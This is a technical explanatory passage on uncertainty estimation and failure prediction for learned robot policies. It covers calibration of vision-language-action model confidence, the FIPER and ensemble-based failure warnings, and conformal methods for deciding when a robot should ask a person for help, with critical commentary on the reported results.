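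Whether unequal coverage is acceptable depends on the penalties the engineers assign to misses. Here a miss on a wet floor counts the same as one on a dry floor. If the robot slides into beds at higher speed when the floor is wet, those misses should carry a larger penalty, and if the difference is large enough, the best coverage is higher on wet floors. Unequal coverage is reasonable when engineers can credibly estimate how bad each kind of miss is and the people affected accept the trade-off. Even then, an overall average isn't enough to find the best assignment, because the calculation uses the error distribution on each floor.

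Wang and Dobriban tested their method on chest X-rays with four possible labels and four responses, such as antibiotics or further tests. They compared it with an older rule that uses only the labels in the prediction set, and with a rule that treats the model's calibrated probabilities as correct. With moderate losses, the rule based on calibrated probabilities had the lowest average loss but made many more critical mistakes, which means choosing the worst possible response to the true condition. The new method made fewer critical mistakes than the older rule but had a slightly higher average loss.

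They then multiplied the losses for severe mistakes by ten. The new method made almost no critical mistakes, while the older rule's average loss rose sharply as α increased. A low average loss therefore protected patients from the worst mistakes only when the loss table penalized those mistakes heavily enough. In a simplified driving test on photographs, no alternative had a lower average loss than the new method.

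Neither test compared equal with unequal coverage, so the tests don't show how much of the improvement came from the unequal assignment. Part of it came from the formula for choosing actions, which also reduced losses when Wang and Dobriban applied it to ordinary conformal sets. Their theory assumes that the coverage in each situation is known, which data alone cannot guarantee. The practical algorithm estimates the best assignment from a predictive model and guarantees only the overall coverage, so a poor model could leave coverage on wet floors far below the intended 73%.

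## Learned policies that estimate whether the current attempt will succeed

Suppose the hospital robot gets an arm and has to clear cups from bedside tables. Its engineers have no equation for how a gripper closes around a cup, so they train a neural network, called a policy, on recorded demonstrations to turn camera images directly into arm movements. They want to know whether this attempt will succeed, early enough for the robot to stop or call a nurse, and a margin in centimetres is of little use for that.

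Some vision-language-action models, which also take a written instruction (as in the SentryVLA tests), pick movements the way a language model picks words. They divide each component of the movement into small intervals, called tokens, and choose the most probable token for each component. Diffusion and flow policies instead start from random numbers and change them in small steps into a short sequence of commands. Because the starting numbers vary, the same policy may grasp a cup by the handle one time and by the rim the next.

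### Images instead of speeds and floors

The decision tree that found separate margins for slippery floors used a few numbers, such as the robot's speed. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and the distance between two images is a poor measure of how similar the situations are. Moving the camera by a centimetre changes most pixels but hardly changes the right movement. Swapping in a transparent cup makes the grasp much harder, although few pixels change. Methods that assume similar situations have similar errors therefore need a better measure of similarity.

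In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) add that engineers rarely have access to the data behind the pretrained parts of such a policy. Even with that data, it would be unclear what counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. The group also thinks ensembles, which compare several separately trained models, take too much computation for models this large. They recommend methods such as conformal prediction, which engineers can add to a trained model with few assumptions.

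Feedback is also scarcer. Braking to a stop gives an error in centimetres within seconds, but clearing a cup takes many commands and gives only a success or failure at the end. If the attempt fails, the result doesn't show which command was wrong. Uncertainty about which of two movements to make doesn't necessarily predict failure, since both may be good.

### Confidence from action probabilities

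The simplest signal uses the probabilities that a token-based policy already computes. OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, chooses one token for each of seven components of the movement. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) uses the average probability of the seven chosen tokens as the confidence. If the gripper token has a probability of 0.6 and the other six each have 0.9, the confidence is 0.86.

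This number describes the next movement, but Zollo and Zemel test it as an estimate of whether the whole attempt will succeed. They expect a link because a policy tends to assign high probabilities in familiar situations, where it also succeeds more often. The confidence $C$ is calibrated if

$$P(\text{success} \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c,$$

so that the robot succeeds in 80% of the attempts with a confidence of 80%. To measure the deviation, they sort the attempts by confidence, divide them into 12 equal groups, and compare the average confidence with the success rate in each. The average difference is the expected calibration error.

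One study tested four models, including compressed versions of OpenVLA, on the simulated household tasks of the LIBERO benchmark. It covered 22 combinations of model and task suite, with 500 attempts at ten tasks for each. For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, calibration error tended to be lower where the success rate was higher. The other two, UniVLA and NORA, showed no such clear pattern.

Most of these tests used the confidence before the first movement. In a separate analysis, Zollo and Zemel tracked confidence throughout the attempt. Calibration improved until about halfway and then levelled off or got worse. A policy that has already failed by knocking over a bottle can still assign a high probability to its next movement.

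They also tried two corrections. The first has a language model write 20 rephrasings of the instruction and averages the confidence over all of them, while the robot still acts on the original wording. Across six combinations of model and task suite, this lowered the calibration error in five, by up to roughly 40%. The second adjusts each component's probability $p_d$ separately with a fitted curve before averaging:

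$$\tilde c = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_d p_d + b_d)}} .$$

The constants $a_d$ and $b_d$ come from attempts with known results. Separate curves make sense because the calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between components. In some cases, separate curves lowered the overall error by almost 20% compared with one curve for the averaged confidence.

### What a low calibration error leaves open

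Suppose the hospital robot succeeds with 95% of ceramic cups and 20% of transparent ones, and 80% of the cups are ceramic. Its overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 80%. A policy that reports 80% before every attempt has a calibration error of zero, but its estimate is too low for ceramic cups and too high for transparent ones. A nurse who relies on this estimate would leave the robot alone with a transparent cup that it will probably drop.

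If every $a_d$ is zero, the fitted curves give a confidence that doesn't depend on the image, and suitable values of $b_d$ make it equal to the overall success rate. A drop in calibration error after fitting the curves therefore doesn't show that the confidence got better at separating successful attempts from failed ones.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), does improve with this separation. For the hospital robot, it falls from 0.16 with a constant 80% to 0.07 with the correct rate for each kind of cup. In Zollo and Zemel's analysis over time, averaging the confidence over all steps so far improved the Brier score but generally raised the calibration error, because failed attempts got lower values that were still far too high.

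Zollo and Zemel compared each model with a constant prediction equal to its mean confidence to see how much of the calibration was due to the average alone. The agreement between mean confidence and success rate explained only part of the pattern across task suites. With about 42 attempts per group and a true success rate of 80%, chance alone puts the observed rate off by about 5 percentage points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model can show a calibration error of that size unless the software corrects for it.

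Even a perfectly calibrated confidence of 80% is only the average success rate over all attempts with that confidence, so the nurse needs to know whether those attempts mix ceramic and transparent cups. Zollo and Zemel caution that a low average error in one setting does not guarantee calibration in general, and they tested only simulated robots on mostly familiar tasks.

For example, a robot putting a wine bottle on a rack could use the signal to decide when to stop. It would stop if it was close to an object and its confidence was among the lowest 10% for that stage of the task. In one run, confidence fell well before the robot knocked the bottle over, so stopping would have helped. In another, it fell during a grasp that succeeded. These examples are hand-picked, and the stage of the task was computed from the length of the finished run, which a robot doesn't know while it is still working.

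### Unfamiliar images combined with undecided movements

Diffusion and flow policies don't provide token probabilities, so the warning system FIPER uses two other signals (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*).

The first signal measures how unfamiliar the camera image is. It uses two small networks on top of the policy's image encoder. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's output on images from successful runs. The score is the distance between the two outputs, $\|f(O) - g(O)\|$. It is small for images like those in training and usually larger for unfamiliar ones, because the second network was not trained to match the first on them.

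The second signal measures the policy's uncertainty about which commands to give. The software samples many command sequences from the policy for the same image, divides the possible positions at each future step into bins, and computes each step's entropy, $-\sum_b p_b \ln p_b$, where $p_b$ is the share of samples in bin $b$. It then sums these entropies over the steps.

Entropy works better here than the standard deviation of the samples. If half the samples pass 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half 10 cm to the right, the standard deviation is 10 cm, but the entropy is only 0.69 because the samples fill two bins. If the samples are spread evenly over ten bins between those positions, the standard deviation falls to about 6 cm and the entropy rises to 2.3. The second case is more worrying because many samples would hit the obstacle.

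FIPER adds up each signal over the last few steps and warns only if both totals exceed their thresholds. An unfamiliar image alone doesn't trigger a warning, because the policy may handle it well. Römer and colleagues set the thresholds with conformal prediction, using 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones. The real tasks were folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. The researchers then changed the objects or starting positions to cause failures.

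The table shows average results for several versions. The last column is calculated for a robot that fails in 10% of its attempts.

| Warning when | Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both signals are high | separate for each time step | 91% | 35% | 22% |
| both signals are high | band for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 33% |
| both signals are high | one constant | 59% | 13% | 34% |
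| either signal is high | one constant | 93% | 57% | 15% |

Römer and colleagues prefer the version in the first row, which on average warns after about 30% of the maximum run length. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, is 78%, compared with 69% for the best earlier method. They chose the threshold type and the number of steps to add up using results on the same five tasks. They did this for every method, so the comparison is fair, but all the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

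The theorem limits only false alarms. For a new successful run of the same kind as the calibration runs,

$$P(\text{warning at any time}) \le \delta .$$

The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, because the calibration data contain no failures. Feldman and colleagues' warning system does limit them, but it needs examples of unsafe runs (see "Separate safety margins for separate groups of situations"). The guarantee also doesn't cover the preferred version, whose thresholds hold at each time step separately, so the chance of a false alarm grows over the run.

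For the other versions, the group averaged its results over values of δ from 1% to 10%, so false alarms should have averaged at most 5.5%. The measured rates were 13% and 16%, which doesn't contradict the theorem, because many of the successful test runs involved changed objects or positions. The group also trained the image networks on the same runs it used to set the thresholds, which violates an assumption of the proof. Ten runs are also too few for most of these values of δ, because by the usual calculation they give a finite threshold only when δ is about 9% or more.

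### Disagreement between two copies of a policy

Entropy also includes aleatoric uncertainty, for example when demonstrators did the task in many different ways. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of a flow policy to isolate the epistemic part. Both copies come from fine-tuning the same pretrained model on the same data, but in a different order, which takes much less compute than training two models from scratch.

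At each small step from random numbers to commands, a flow policy computes a velocity, the direction and speed of the next change. The software works as follows:

1. **Start from noise.** It draws random numbers $x_0$ and lets the first copy turn them into commands in ten steps.
2. **Compare velocities.** At every intermediate point $x_s$, it computes the velocities $v_1$ and $v_2$ that the two copies return for that same point.
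3. **Weight the differences.** It averages
$$\frac{s}{1-s}\,\big\|v_1(x_s) - v_2(x_s)\big\|^2$$
over the steps, where $s$ runs from 0 to 0.9.
4. **Repeat.** It does the same along the second copy's path and for several random starts, then averages the results.

The weight is 0 at the first step, 1 halfway and 9 at the last step. The group derives this weight from a theorem that expresses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, in terms of the velocities. If both copies have learned the same two ways to grasp a cup, their velocities agree everywhere and the score is zero. Comparing finished movements would show a large difference whenever one copy produced a grasp by the handle and the other a grasp by the rim. But a low score doesn't mean the movement is right, because both copies come from the same model and can share its mistakes.

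In one test, the group ranked ten long LIBERO tasks by average uncertainty score at the start of an attempt and by success rate. They reversed the sign of the rank correlation, so 1 means that success always falls as uncertainty rises. Averaged over 15 rounds of further training, the correlation was 0.71 for a policy called SmolVLA and 0.53 and 0.44 for two others. A single round would be weak evidence, because ten unrelated pairs of numbers give a rank correlation beyond 0.65 in either direction about 5% of the time.

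A rank correlation also ignores how large the differences are. Scores that rank three tasks correctly get the same correlation whether the tasks' success rates are 99%, 98% and 97% or 90%, 50% and 10%. Since the group averaged the scores within each task, the result doesn't show whether failed attempts at a task had higher scores than successful ones. The signal could therefore rank all ten tasks correctly and still not help decide whether to stop the current attempt.

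Ranking is also enough for deciding where to collect more demonstrations. The group used the score to choose the tasks and starting positions for new demonstrations. After 150 demonstrations on a real robot arm, the average success rate over three tasks was 47%, compared with 39% for the best alternative. In simulation with SmolVLA, choosing the tasks by uncertainty added 11.1 percentage points over choosing them at random, while choosing the starting positions within a task added only 3.4. This difference would fit a signal that is more informative about tasks than about single attempts, though there may also have been less to gain within a task.

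The group's failure warnings test single attempts more directly, because the group set a threshold for each task from 10 or 20 successful runs. Balanced accuracy was 79% on altered LIBERO tasks, 73% on the real arm and 64% on Push-T, where a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Push-T is a single task, so differences between tasks can't explain its 64%, which is only slightly better than guessing (50%). On average, the method's balanced accuracy was 72% and it gave no warning in 81% of successful runs, which implies that it caught about 63% of the failures.

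The strongest alternative in this comparison reached 64%. FIPER's entropy signal, used alone, reached 61%, compared with 74% in the 2025 tests, which used other policies and tasks. So an engineer can't assume a warning system will work as well on a new policy as it did on the last one.

The second copy adds 89 milliseconds to each decision on the real robot. Using four copies raised balanced accuracy on that robot from 73% to 78% but added 251 milliseconds. Adding random noise to the policy's weights, instead of training a second copy, gave 68% and added 29 milliseconds, so some of the computation that Sinha and colleagues consider prohibitive for an ensemble can be avoided.

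### When to ask for help

*Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, a statistically calibrated method for deciding when a robot should ask a person about its next step. A language model rates several possible plans for an instruction, and conformal prediction turns the ratings into a set of plausible plans. If the set contains more than one plan, the robot asks the user which one they want. KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen plan.

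Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop that assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their software samples ten movements from a diffusion policy and uses a learned simulator to predict the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words and rates how well each fits the instruction. It also rates the option "none of these".

Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to insert a block into a hole. Suppose the set contains every option rated at least 30%:

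| Request | Fails to insert | Back left hole | Back right hole | None of these | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hole in the back left corner | 5% | 83% | 7% | 5% | inserts the block |
| The hole on the user's dominant-hand side | 4% | 42% | 39% | 15% | asks "left or right?" |
| The front left hole | 1% | 5% | 7% | 87% | asks a person to guide the arm |

In the last case, the robot records the person's corrections and learns from them.

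The cut-off comes from 80 calibration cases with known answers. Each case's score is 1 minus the lowest rating that any correct option received at any stage of the task. For a target of 85%, the cut-off is 1 minus the 69th smallest score. KnowNo uses the highest-rated correct option instead, which ensures only that the set contains at least one acceptable plan. Yuan and colleagues want all acceptable options in the set, so that the robot asks the user instead of guessing.

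These models are often overconfident. If all ten movements go to the right-hand hole, the model may rate that option very highly for the dominant-hand request. The group therefore has the model first list the user's possible meanings, with a probability for each, and then rate the options separately for each meaning. If there is a 10% chance that the user is left-handed, "none of these" gets a probability of about 10%.

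Yuan and colleagues follow KnowNo's proof and state that the guarantee is marginal, so the 85% is an average over calibration sets and over the requests and scenes the robot could meet. Half of their calibration cases had ambiguous instructions, so prediction sets that were always right for clear requests but right for only 70% of ambiguous ones would still reach 85%. With 80 calibration cases, the standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets is 3.9 percentage points.

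The guarantee is even weaker for requests beyond the policy's abilities. These made up 9 of the 80 calibration cases in simulation, or 11%, below the accepted miss rate of 15%. Under the α/p bound, the guarantee could therefore hold even if the robot never recognised that it was unable to do the task. Measured coverage was generally at least 85%, but the simulated test set contained only five such requests. Even five correct answers out of five would be compatible with a true rate as low as 48% (95% Clopper–Pearson interval).

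The group also measured how often a real arm put a cup into the right bin. Each figure comes from 20 attempts:

| Method | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% |
| Choice by the uncalibrated model | 80% | 50% |
| Calibrated choice with questions | 85% | 65% |
| The same, after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% |

For ambiguous instructions, the increase from 50% to 65% means 13 successes in 20 attempts instead of 10, which could easily be chance. The simulated task gives stronger evidence, with 11 successes in 20 attempts instead of none. On the real arm, calibration reduced wrong movements after an ambiguous instruction from 8 to 2 in 20 attempts, but the number rose to 4 after the robot learned from corrections.

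Learning changes the movements the policy proposes, so the group recalibrates after each round. The guarantee also assumes that the learned simulator predicts every outcome correctly and that the descriptions are accurate. If the simulator shows the cup landing in the bin when it would tip over the edge, the set can contain the "right" option and the attempt will still fail.
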